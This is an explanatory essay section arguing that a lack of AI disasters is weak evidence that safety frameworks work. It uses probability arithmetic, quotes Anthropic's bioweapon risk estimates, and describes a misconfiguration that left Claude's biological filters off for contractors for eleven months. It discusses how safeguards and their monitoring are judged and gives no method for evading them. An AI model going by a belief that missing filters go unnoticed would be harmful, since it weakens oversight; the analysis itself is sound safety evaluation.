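### Why the absence of a catastrophe proves little

No AI model has yet caused a disaster on the scale that the frameworks were meant to prevent. This is weak evidence that the frameworks work, because such disasters would be rare anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frameworks halve the yearly chance of a disaster from 10% to 5%. The chance of three years without one would then be 73% without frameworks (0.9^3) and 86% with them (0.95^3). Three such years would favour the view that frameworks work by only about 1.2 to 1. Reaching 10 to 1 would take 43 years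 without a disaster.

The real risk may be much smaller, which makes the effect even harder to see. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimates of the risk from new biological and chemical weapons, which at the high end come to about 1 in 50 per decade. He thinks this is too low, but if it were right and safeguards made no difference, the chance of a decade without such a catastrophe would still be 98%.

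The early years were also a weak test of the frameworks. Until 2025, developers generally judged that their models could not give serious help with a weapon, so the strongest safeguards had little to prevent.

Smaller failures happen more often and are more informative, if companies look for them and report them. Because of a faulty setting, tens of thousands of contractors used Claude without its biological filters for eleven months, and Anthropic found no sign of serious misuse. If nobody had discovered the fault, people might have taken the lack of apparent misuse as proof that the filters were working.
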